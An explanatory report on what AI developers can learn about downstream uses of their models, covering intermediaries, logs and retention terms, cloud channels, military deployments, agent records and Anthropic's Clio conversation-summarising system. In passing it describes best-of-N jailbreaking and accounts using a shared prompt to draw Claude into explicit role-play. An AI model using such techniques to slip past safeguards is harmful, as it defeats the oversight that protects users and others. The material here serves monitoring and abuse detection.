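# How much AI developers can know about downstream uses of their models

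## What would a developer need to know about use, and who stands in between?

Downstream use is whatever people do with an AI model after its developer has released it. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or DeepSeek. The core of a model is its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input (a prompt) into an output. Most of the best-known models are general-purpose, so a law firm may draft letters with the same model that an emergency department uses to rank patients. No developer can list such uses in advance, and tests before release can't fully reveal them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observes that testers mostly work in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users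 do.

Developers have practical and legal reasons to learn more about how their models are used. Some customers will try to use a model for fraud or hacking, and a developer can close their accounts only if it notices the misuse. Developers also forecast risks before release and need to find out whether they were right. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring after release as a comparison of real outcomes with those earlier analyses, and lists the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI among the documents that require it. Ordinary faults, such as invented facts or a habit of agreeing with the user, may appear only when real people ask their own questions. As for legal duties, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points to two articles of the EU AI Act, one on reporting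 metrics after a system reaches the market and the other on documenting serious incidents.

### The path of one request

An imaginary hospital buys a triage tool, software that helps emergency staff decide which patients to see first. The firm that makes the tool rents a model from a cloud host, and another company developed that model.

A nurse types that a 58-year-old man has had a tight chest since the morning and has a pulse of 104. The tool adds the firm's standing instructions, perhaps with a few lines from the patient's record, and sends it all through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model and receives answers. The host checks that the request comes from a paying account, runs the model on its own machines and sends back a suggested level of urgency. The nurse then follows or overrules the suggestion.

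Each party can record different information. The hospital knows the patient and the nurse, and in a few days it will know whether the man had a heart attack, but it may not know which model produced the suggestion. The tool maker can record the nurse's login, the text she typed, the answer, and whether she overruled it. The host can record the account, the time, the length of the request and, unless a contract forbids it, the full prompt and output. Engineers call such records telemetry. But the account belongs to the tool maker, so the host's records may not identify the nurse or even the hospital. The developer may receive only the totals used to calculate what the host pays it.

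Stein and colleagues describe the same division in general terms. Application makers receive their users' data. The host also receives and processes it, though users and application makers often expect privacy from the host. One company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT as developer, host and application maker. In other cases the roles are split between companies. Microsoft hosts Mistral Large for the French developer Mistral, and the language-learning company Duolingo built Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4. Every company between the developer and the end user is an intermediary that has to agree to pass information on.

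An intermediary can give a developer information about its users without naming them. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* asks application makers to attach a fixed code for each end user, which they produce by hashing (scrambling) a username or email address. OpenAI can then tell that one user keeps breaking its rules without knowing who that user is. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many developers' models, warns its customers that requests without an identifier all reach the model provider under one account-level identity, so a block that one end user triggers can affect everyone on the account. In the hospital's case, the whole emergency department could lose its tool because one person misused it.

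It also matters whose machines run the model. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models, the models run in accounts that the models' developers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. On Microsoft's Foundry, by contrast, Anthropic runs its Claude models on infrastructure it manages and processes the prompts, while Microsoft handles identity and billing, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn that cites Microsoft's documentation. So what Anthropic can see of a customer's use of Claude depends on which cloud the customer picked.

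That arrangement can change quickly, and customers care about it. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers could use it only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, protested that customers had chosen Bedrock because developers could not see their data. AWS's current documentation, *Data retention*, states that AWS itself carries out the human review Anthropic requires and shares no content with Anthropic. A hospital that puts patients' records in its prompts is paying partly to keep them from the developer.

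### Three kinds of release

The triage tool uses a closed model, one whose weights stay with the developer or its hosting partners, so users can reach it only through an app or an API. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. The tool maker could then install the model on the hospital's own servers, and the developer would no longer see how it was used. The third kind of release is a published method, which is a paper or code that describes a training technique or design, without a model. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) classes papers and training code as components that help others replicate a model, separately from access to the model itself. Anyone who follows the method produces a new model and becomes its developer.

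These are points on a range of access, which Solaiman divides into six levels, from fully closed, where nobody outside the organisation can use the system, through staged, hosted, API and downloadable access to fully open, where the training data and other components are also public. In a staged release, the developer deliberately moves along this range. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and used the time between releases for research into possible harms. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that convenes companies, academics and civil society, discusses a version of this in which the developer first offers a model through an API and watches for unexpected harms. It publishes the weights only later, and then loses most of its ability to observe use.

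The period can end early if the weights leak, as those of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion did in 2022, 12 days after hosted access began. Gated release, in which the developer chooses who gets access, has a similar weakness when approved users can download the model. Solaiman notes that these users can pass on the weights or share their login, and that the developer cannot fully monitor whether they do.

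Not everyone who uses a freely downloadable model runs it on their own hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether a model is available from who can actually use it. It estimates that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers, while small models with 8 billion parameters can run on a personal computer. A tool maker without that kind of money would rent the large model from a host. The host would have records of the model's use, but it may have no contract with Meta that obliges it to report anything.

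### Volume, purpose, user and effect

A developer may want to know who uses its model, how much, for what, and with what result. Stein and colleagues instead sort the information into three groups: how companies integrate a model and how much they use it, what happens inside applications, and impacts and incidents. Their scheme follows the supply chain, since hosts usually hold the first group and application makers the second. It has no single place for the user's identity, which is often the hardest thing for a developer to get.

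Volume is the easiest thing to measure and the least informative. Suppose the host's meter shows 40,000 requests a day from the triage firm's account. Those requests could come from 40,000 patients, from 5,000 patients if the tool queries the model eight times for each, or from a test that an engineer forgot to switch off. Stein and colleagues call total volume a coarse measure, useful mainly for tracking how widespread AI applications are and how fast they grow.

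Reading prompts helps a developer infer a user's purpose, but only to a point. A question about chest pain and a pulse of 104 could come from a nurse treating a patient, a nursing student doing an exercise, or a novelist. Rao and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers as admitting that Clio, the company's system for summarising conversations, cannot definitively establish what a user intended by a request. The tool maker's standing instructions sometimes make the purpose plain, if the developer can see them.

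A developer who correctly guesses what a model is being used for may still not know who is using it. If a nurse and a frightened patient at home ask the same question and get the same bad suggestion, the nurse has the training to overrule it, but the patient may simply stay in bed. One participant in NIST's workshops, discussing children, elder care and doctors' offices, said that who is using the system "changes the stakes". The host's account records identify who pays, but that may not be the person using the system.

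The effects of use are the furthest from the developer's view. If the triage tool rated chest pain in women slightly too low, no single conversation would look wrong, because each suggestion would fall within the range a reasonable clinician might choose. The error would show only when somebody used hospital records to compare outcomes for thousands of patients by sex. The hospital would also need some idea of what its nurses would have decided without the tool. Rao and colleagues cite the same worry from the literature on incident reporting, where a harm may be spread over thousands of people and invisible in any individual case.

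Knowing a model's effects is not enough to work out the rest, either. A hospital that finds three missed heart attacks cannot tell whether other hospitals have found any. Three among 300 patients would be a disaster, while three among 3 million might be better than nurses manage without the tool, but only the tool maker or the host can supply the total number of patients. The hospital may also not know that the model changed the week before. This is why Stein and colleagues want governments to link records of use with reports of incidents instead of collecting them separately. The drawback is that somebody has to combine data that patients, hospitals and companies have good reasons to keep apart.

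### What NIST found along the chain

NIST's report on monitoring, AI 800-4, which Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, is the most systematic account of these obstacles so far. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 people from US federal agencies, one with 26 invited experts from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. The staff also reviewed 87 research papers, which they gathered by starting with 23 and following citations. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme.

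The paper describes information sharing in the field as immature. According to the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which it quotes, developers do not know how customers use their model unless a deployer (the company that puts it to use) monitors that use, or hears about it from its own customers, and passes the information up. The index is an academic project that scores AI companies on what they disclose. Participants complained that customers lack information too. Companies that buy AI applications said they could not see what those applications did with their data, and some employers did not know which AI services their staff were using on personal accounts.

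The parties that hold information about use have little reason to share it, and sometimes no right to. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and companies promise privacy to their business customers. Workshop participants also cited trade secrets and a lack of incentives to report incidents. Some companies already have useful data but make little use of it, and one participant thought people should examine telemetry more closely for patterns of use. Others found it difficult to keep logs at all when a system runs across many machines. Participants did not agree on who should do the monitoring.

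NIST's method is better suited to identifying problems than to measuring them. The report shows that practitioners keep running into these barriers, but not how often a developer lacks a particular fact. The largest workshop leaned towards academia, with about 84 participants describing themselves as academic researchers and about 24 as working for compute providers or model hosts, although people could choose more than one role. The statement about dependence on deployers fits the triage tool well but ChatGPT poorly, because OpenAI runs everything from the user's screen to the model and needs no permission to look at its own logs beyond what the law and its own terms require.

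Public disclosures supply few of these numbers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found them most opaque about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the team also rewrote many of its questions. Some of the new questions cover only the distribution channels "for which the developer has usage data", which implies that the developer has none for other channels.

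The index counts what companies publish, so a developer with a low score may still know how its models are used. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that developers increasingly share information in private. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 developers for it, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). When a developer publishes nothing about who uses its model, an outsider often cannot tell whether the developer lacks the data or has shared them only with a government.

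## What do the records of a hosted model show, and who holds them?

A company that runs its own model has to record something about every request, at least for billing. Each request comes from a network address and includes an API key, a long password that ties it to a customer's account. The service counts the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the prompt and the answer, because providers usually charge by the token. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), a version Google has since replaced, listed the data the company collected from paying customers apart from their text, including billing history, token counts, safety-filter triggers, crash reports, device identifiers and IP addresses.

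The table below matches the usual records to volume, purpose, user and effect.

| Record | Bears mostly on | What the developer still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Account and API key | User | Who is using the customer's application |
| Payment details | User | Whether the person paying is the person using |
| Network address | User, by rough location | Where people are, if requests come from the customer's server |
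| Model name and token counts | Volume | How many people are behind the requests |
| Prompt and standing instructions | Purpose, sometimes user | Whether what the user wrote is true |
| Output | Purpose | What anyone did with the answer |
| Safety-filter results | Purpose, when it looks harmful | Misuse that the filter misses |
| Tool calls and their results | Purpose and effect | What happened after the last call |

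A developer can learn more from usage numbers alone than a customer might expect. An account that sends 50,000 tokens at a time and gets 200 back is probably sorting or summarising long documents, and one that stops sending requests at six every evening probably belongs to an office. OpenAI calls account information, usage statistics and billing records "system data" and treats them separately from customer content. A developer may therefore be able to keep the usage numbers even when a contract bars it from keeping the text.

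### How long providers keep the text

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These can include prompts and responses sent through its API, along with the results of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. OpenAI may keep the logs longer if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people from harm. Some features also need to store text to work. For example, a conversation that a customer saves on OpenAI's servers stays there until the customer deletes it.

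Anthropic's *API and data retention* also sets a standard retention period of 30 days, though Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it. Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's Gemini models and other companies' models, keeps less. For most Google models, it logs prompts only when a classifier detects suspicious activity and stores them for up to 90 days, according to *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, a contract separate from the standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default, so Google may know less about a bank's use of Gemini than about a hobbyist's.

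Few employees can open these logs. For its strongest models, Anthropic promises in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that no staff can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Google's *Abuse monitoring* similarly limits human review of flagged Gemini API content to authorised employees. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a separate set of API call logs, which are kept solely for the customer's benefit and are private to the customer's project. Customers can choose to share these logs with Google as feedback.

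Customers with sensitive data can ask for a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after answering, subject to stated exceptions. Classifiers can still check the text while the provider's machines process it, but nobody can read it later. If the police tell a developer on Friday that one of these customers ran a fraud on Monday, the developer will have only Monday's token counts, unless a classifier flagged something at the time.

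Zero-retention contracts have important exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. The contracts also don't cover some features, because those features have to store data. For example, Anthropic's batch processing, which handles large jobs in the background, keeps data for 29 days. Anthropic doesn't block zero-retention customers from using it, so a programmer may use it without realizing that their employer's contract doesn't cover it.

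Google customers who want zero data retention have to do much of the setup themselves. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* tells them to leave request logging off and to turn off storage in each call to one of its APIs. They also have to avoid the features that base answers on Google Search or Google Maps, because they can't disable storage in either. The Search feature stores search queries for up to three days, and the Maps feature stores prompts and outputs for 30 days.

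### Retention as a condition of access

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic made 30 days of data retention a condition of using Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 on every platform that offered them. It calls models with this condition Covered Models, and by November its *Covered Models* listed six. Other Claude models stayed under their old terms.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. A safety system that checks each request and then discards it cannot connect them. Anthropic made the same argument about espionage and data extortion, where a campaign may consist of many harmless-looking tasks. It later added stolen credentials, since spotting a thief who uses a customer's key requires knowing what that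 customer's traffic normally looks like.

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to accept these terms. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine related requests together while the text stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but none of the text. The customer sees the full alert and can share more if it wants to appeal.

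In its current documentation, however, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

Anthropic then announced a similar design, developed with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic, and the customer's staff receive the flags and investigate. In the meantime, eligible customers get zero retention on the Fable models; on Amazon Bedrock, this lasts through December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

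This scheme should work well against someone who steals a bank's key, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It is weaker if the customer is misusing the model, since the flag would go to the company responsible for the misuse. Limiting the scheme to eligible customers presumably reduces that risk, and with OpenAI's version the developer at least learns what kind of activity set off the alert. But a developer with only a category and a severity score will struggle to tell a real attack from a false alarm without the customer's help.

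### The same model through different channels

*Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (InfoQ, 2026) reported that Fable 5 customers on Bedrock at first had to let it pass their text to Anthropic. Bedrock no longer does so. AWS now keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic and analyses it automatically. OpenAI does not receive customers' text either.

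Anthropic may still learn the names of a few customers, because AWS and the model's developer decide together which accounts can use these models without retention. A bank that asks for an exemption has probably made itself known to Anthropic. To stop another Bedrock customer, Anthropic would normally have to ask AWS, which can suspend accounts that break AWS's terms or a developer's.

The documents about Google Cloud conflict. Google Cloud tells customers that they must agree to share prompts and responses with Anthropic to use Fable 5, but Anthropic writes that retained data stays within the cloud provider's environment. Google's statement mentions only the two models from June, so it may reflect older rules that have since changed, as they did on Bedrock. Google Cloud also offers a version of Claude that Anthropic manages, and Anthropic itself processes the data for that version.

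A routing service such as OpenRouter adds another company between the model's developer and the end user. If the service's customers supply a code for each end user, the service can pass it on to the developer. Vercel does this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*.

| Channel | Who can see the text | Who knows the customer | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
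| Developer's own app | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Developer's direct API | Developer, within its retention terms | Developer knows the paying organisation, which knows its own users | Developer |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS, for models that require retention | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud | Google, or Anthropic for the version of Claude it manages | Google | Google, and Anthropic where it manages the model |
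| Microsoft Foundry (Claude) | Anthropic | Microsoft | Microsoft through the subscription, Anthropic by refusing requests |
| Routing service | The router and whoever runs the model | The router | Either of them |
| Isolated or classified network | The customer and its contractors | The customer and its contractors | The customer and its contractors |

### One key, 100,000 people

Even on the direct API, where the developer sees most, it may not be able to tell how many people are using its model. Suppose the firm that makes the triage tool also offers a symptom checker to patients. The checker has 100,000 users who each ask three questions a day, and all 300,000 requests reach the developer with the same key, from the same few servers. The developer can read the questions and add up the tokens. But if it sees 40 questions in one day about how much of a painkiller is too much, it can't tell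 whether they came from 40 worried parents or from one person in danger.

OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by level of risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI emails a warning, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it stops that organisation's access to the model. As in the emergency department, one person's misuse could therefore leave everyone in the organisation without the tool.

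If the application sends hashed user codes, OpenAI can block a single person instead. The codes are optional, and the application has to send the same one separately to each of OpenAI's APIs. Otherwise a patient who types one question and speaks the next may look like two people. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual code, so a patient it blocks by mistake stays blocked. A real abuser can open a new account unless the firm finds a way to prevent it.

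Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a feature that lets a platform tell Anthropic more about its customers. The platform can register each person it serves and attach that person's profile to a request. According to Anthropic's *List User Profiles*, a profile can include a name, a country, a hashed email address and the date the person opened an account. It also distinguishes the end users of an application from companies to which the platform resells Claude. The platform supplies all these details and Anthropic does not verify them, so a careless platform could register all its customers under one name. Checking identity documents is a separate process.

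Nor could anyone at Anthropic read 300,000 questions a day without a summarising tool such as Clio.

### Military and classified networks

Some customers run a closed model on a network with no connection to the internet. A host or contractor installs the model there, and the prompts, outputs and logs stay on that network. The contract may still limit what the customer can do with the model, but the developer has no records of its own to check whether the customer complies.

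In May 2025 Microsoft answered accusations that the Israeli military had used its Azure cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence of this. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on a government cloud that other companies supplied.

In August, the Guardian reported with +972 Magazine and Local Call that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft started another review. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled some of the storage and AI services that a unit of the ministry was using. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content, only at its own business records, which showed, among other things, the ministry's use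 of storage in the Netherlands. So Microsoft already had some of the relevant records, but apparently did not recognize their significance until journalists reported what the storage was for.

In November 2024 Anthropic announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude through Palantir, which supplies data software to governments. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said that all uses had to follow its policies but that it could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in a particular operation, so it remained unclear whether Anthropic knew of any use in this one.

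Anthropic was more explicit a month later, in its lawsuit against the US government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said in a sworn declaration that the company could not see what military users typed into Claude and could not shut it off. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the government was arguing that the company might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. If Ramasamy was right, Anthropic also had no direct way to find out whether the military was following its policies, and would have had to rely on what Palantir or the Pentagon chose to tell it.

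### What agents add

Agents leave fuller records than chatbots do. An agent is a model that uses tools, for example to search the web or run code. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a short structured request such as an instruction to run a program's tests. Either the developer's servers or the customer's own software carries out the request. The next prompt then includes the result, which the model uses to decide what to do next.

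The developer's service handles both the tool call and its result, even when the tool runs on the customer's laptop. Anthropic, for instance, runs web searches on its own servers, while the customer's machine runs shell commands, edits files and takes screenshots. Zero retention can cover all of these, but it doesn't cover code execution on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic may keep data from those sessions for up to 30 days.

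Some agent records last much longer than ordinary API logs. Anthropic stores transcripts of its hosted agents' sessions until the customer deletes them. For organisations that use its Compliance API, a tool for auditing their own staff's use, Anthropic keeps transcripts from apps such as Claude Code for six years by default, unless zero retention applies. Google's research agent, Deep Research, stores prompts and search results for seven days. Google Cloud customers can delete a session early but cannot turn this storage off.

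These records give a developer some evidence of a model's effects outside the conversation, which a chat log rarely does. Suppose the hospital gives an agent access to its calendar. The agent requests a cardiology appointment for Tuesday at nine, and the calendar software returns a confirmation. The developer now has evidence that the model booked an appointment, but doesn't know whether the patient turned up or whether the cardiologist found anything wrong. It can't even be sure that the appointment exists, because an engineer testing the agent on a dummy calendar would get the same confirmation.

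The records of coding agents have a similar gap. A log may show that three tests failed, that the agent edited a file and that all the tests then passed. If the new code crashes the customer's website a month later, the AI developer won't learn of it unless someone reports the crash or asks the same agent to fix the fault.

Other companies may hold part of the record too. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. OpenAI warns that a third party's retention policy covers whatever an agent sends to its MCP server. If an agent orders a part through a supplier's server, the developer may see the order number, while the supplier knows whether it shipped the part and the customer returned it.

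## How do developers summarise millions of conversations?

A developer that stores its users' conversations still has to find out what is in them. Users of a popular chatbot send millions of messages a day, many of them private and some distressing to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's approach. Claude reads a sample of conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. The team compares the result to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

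### From one conversation to a category

An analyst first chooses which attributes, called facets, Clio should extract from every conversation in the sample. An ordinary program can work out some facets, such as the number of messages. For others, such as the task the user wanted done, a small Claude model reads the conversation and writes a description of at most two sentences. The model is instructed to leave out phone numbers and all proper nouns, including the names of people and places.

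One of the paper's examples comes from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A user asked, in broken English, how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further). Claude summarised this as a request for code or guidance on reducing that load.

Another program then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. k can be in the thousands, but Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because spammers could use them to estimate how much traffic they could send before Clio put it in a group of its own.

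A larger Claude model names each group, or cluster, after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside it. The name should fit only the summaries inside. The graphics-processor question was in the cluster named "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation".

Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It gathers similar clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to a category and renames each category to suit its contents. These steps repeat until a few dozen categories remain at the top, with much of the detail lost. The graphics-processor question ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", together with another user's question about metaphysics.

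Clio protects privacy at four points. The first summaries leave out personal details. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and the model that names the clusters is also instructed to omit private information. Finally, Claude audits the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information. These measures don't guarantee privacy mathematically. Differential privacy would, by adding random noise so that one person's data barely affects the result, but it is difficult to apply to written descriptions.

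The paper puts the cost of summarising 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so a developer that has the text can easily afford it.

### Testing the summaries

The researchers measured Clio's accuracy on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Claude wrote 19,476 of these, in 15 languages and 20 categories. Clio grouped them without help, then assigned each group to one of the 20 categories, which the researchers supplied. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set covering 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the artificial conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the categories.

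They also checked 200 summaries of real conversations by hand and found that 96% were accurate. The mistakes came mostly from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a separate manual check of 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters, an average of 3% of each cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there, though many of these mistakes were subtle.

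The 94% figure probably overstates Clio's accuracy a little. Claude both wrote and sorted the test conversations, and a conversation written to fit a category is likely to be tidier than a real user's. The test also covers only topics. It can't show whether Clio correctly identifies what users are trying to do, because the artificial conversations had no real users.

To check privacy, another Claude-based program rated text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. Among the first summaries, the share was about 1.5%, and no final cluster description scored below 4. (The paper's text gives the sample as 5,000 conversations, but one of its tables lists 25,000.) The program rated 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the team acknowledges that the protections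 could still fail together if every stage missed the same kind of personal detail.

### What Clio found about abuse

When Anthropic looks for abuse, it switches off two of the protections, the minimum cluster size and the final audit. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a cluster back to the accounts in it.

In one such run, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam. Accounts in a second network all used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. A third set of accounts was reselling access to Claude. Staff investigated each cluster before closing any accounts. Some of these groups varied their wording enough to defeat a simple search for matching text, but Clio still grouped their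 conversations because the meaning was the same.

Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers had been flagging CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, while often missing translations of sexually explicit text.

Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is much less useful for detecting a person who does something terrible once. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't show that a harmful use is absent.

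### Whose conversations do the published studies cover?

Anthropic has since renamed Clio Anthropic Insights, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now publish regular figures from automated readings of their users' conversations.

OpenAI's first large study was Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by its own economists and David Deming of Harvard. Automated classifiers sorted a sample of messages into categories that the researchers had defined, so that no person had to read them. OpenAI puts the total at 1.5 million conversations. The study follows the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults were using it. Over 700 million people a week were then sending more than 18 billion messages, according to Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*

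The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations, and programming made up a fairly small share. On Claude.ai, coding made up 35% of conversations in the February 2026 sample that Anthropic (2026) analysed. A company would therefore reach quite different conclusions about what people use AI for depending on which product it studied.

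OpenAI now updates its figures regularly. The October edition of its *Signals individual data* (2026) draws only on messages from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans between July 2024 and September 2026. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and warns that it therefore probably understates business and technical use.

The first Signals release showed a steady fall in work-related messages on consumer accounts through December 2025, as Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported. People may have been using ChatGPT less for work, or their employers may have bought them business accounts, which the sample excludes.

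Anthropic's equivalent is its Economic Index, whose latest edition came out in June (Anthropic, 2026). It covers chat, Cowork (an agent for office work), the coding agent Claude Code, and API traffic that comes directly to Anthropic. Earlier editions each studied a single week, while this one samples conversations continuously, so it can show how use changes with the time and date. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and the personal share of chat and Cowork conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

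| Study | Covers | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, published results | Claude.ai Free and Pro | Team, Enterprise, API and zero-retention customers |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Consumer ChatGPT | Business accounts and the API |
| OpenAI's Signals individual data | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Enterprise accounts, Codex and the API |
| Anthropic's Economic Index, June 2026 | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and the direct API | API traffic that goes through another company |

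The hospital's triage tool would be missing from all four because it reaches its model through a cloud host. OpenAI's separate data set on organisations, Enterprise Signals, is also limited to customers whose records OpenAI can use.

### A topic is not a purpose

A cluster called "writing code" could include a hospital's booking system, a student's homework and a fake bank website. Most other types of output can also serve very different purposes. The June Economic Index introduced a classifier that labels each conversation's main output, and identified an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Explanations were the most common (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Anthropic notes that the type of output doesn't show its purpose, so Claude also labels each conversation as work, personal or coursework.

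For some outputs, the type is a good clue to whether a conversation is for work or personal use. Work accounted for 82% of the conversations that produced database queries, and more than 80% of those that produced recipes were personal. The type is almost no help for plans and strategies, which split 44% work to 49% personal because the category includes both business strategies and holiday itineraries, or for translations, which split 42% to 44%.

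A developer worried about fraud wants to know whose work a conversation involves and how that work affects other people. Even a correct label of "work" leaves both questions unanswered, since it also applies to a fraudster writing invoices. The developer can check the label only against the conversation that Claude has already read.

To check its inferences about users, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic thinks managers mostly use Claude for things other than managing. Managers may also have been more willing to answer the survey, which was not representative. Either way, guessing users' jobs from their tasks would have missed most of the managers.

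Counting sessions can also mislead a developer about which uses matter. In a November 2026 study of scientific research, Anthropic found that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Yet the scientists it surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

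### Errors when a model does the labelling

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of how people use Claude: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations on consumer accounts, but not the conversations themselves. Anthropic (2026) reports that the results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions, and that errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

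The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the labels with the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative chat than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's wording was faulty.

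Forcing Claude to answer a question about every conversation is a common source of error. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who asks what each user thinks of running. Claude might label someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is a stationary hobby. Similarly, if a safety team asks what went wrong in every conversation, Claude will find something each time, and the team will conclude that its product is in terrible shape. Anthropic recommends giving Claude a "nothing notable" option, or first using a separate classifier to pick out the conversations worth asking about.

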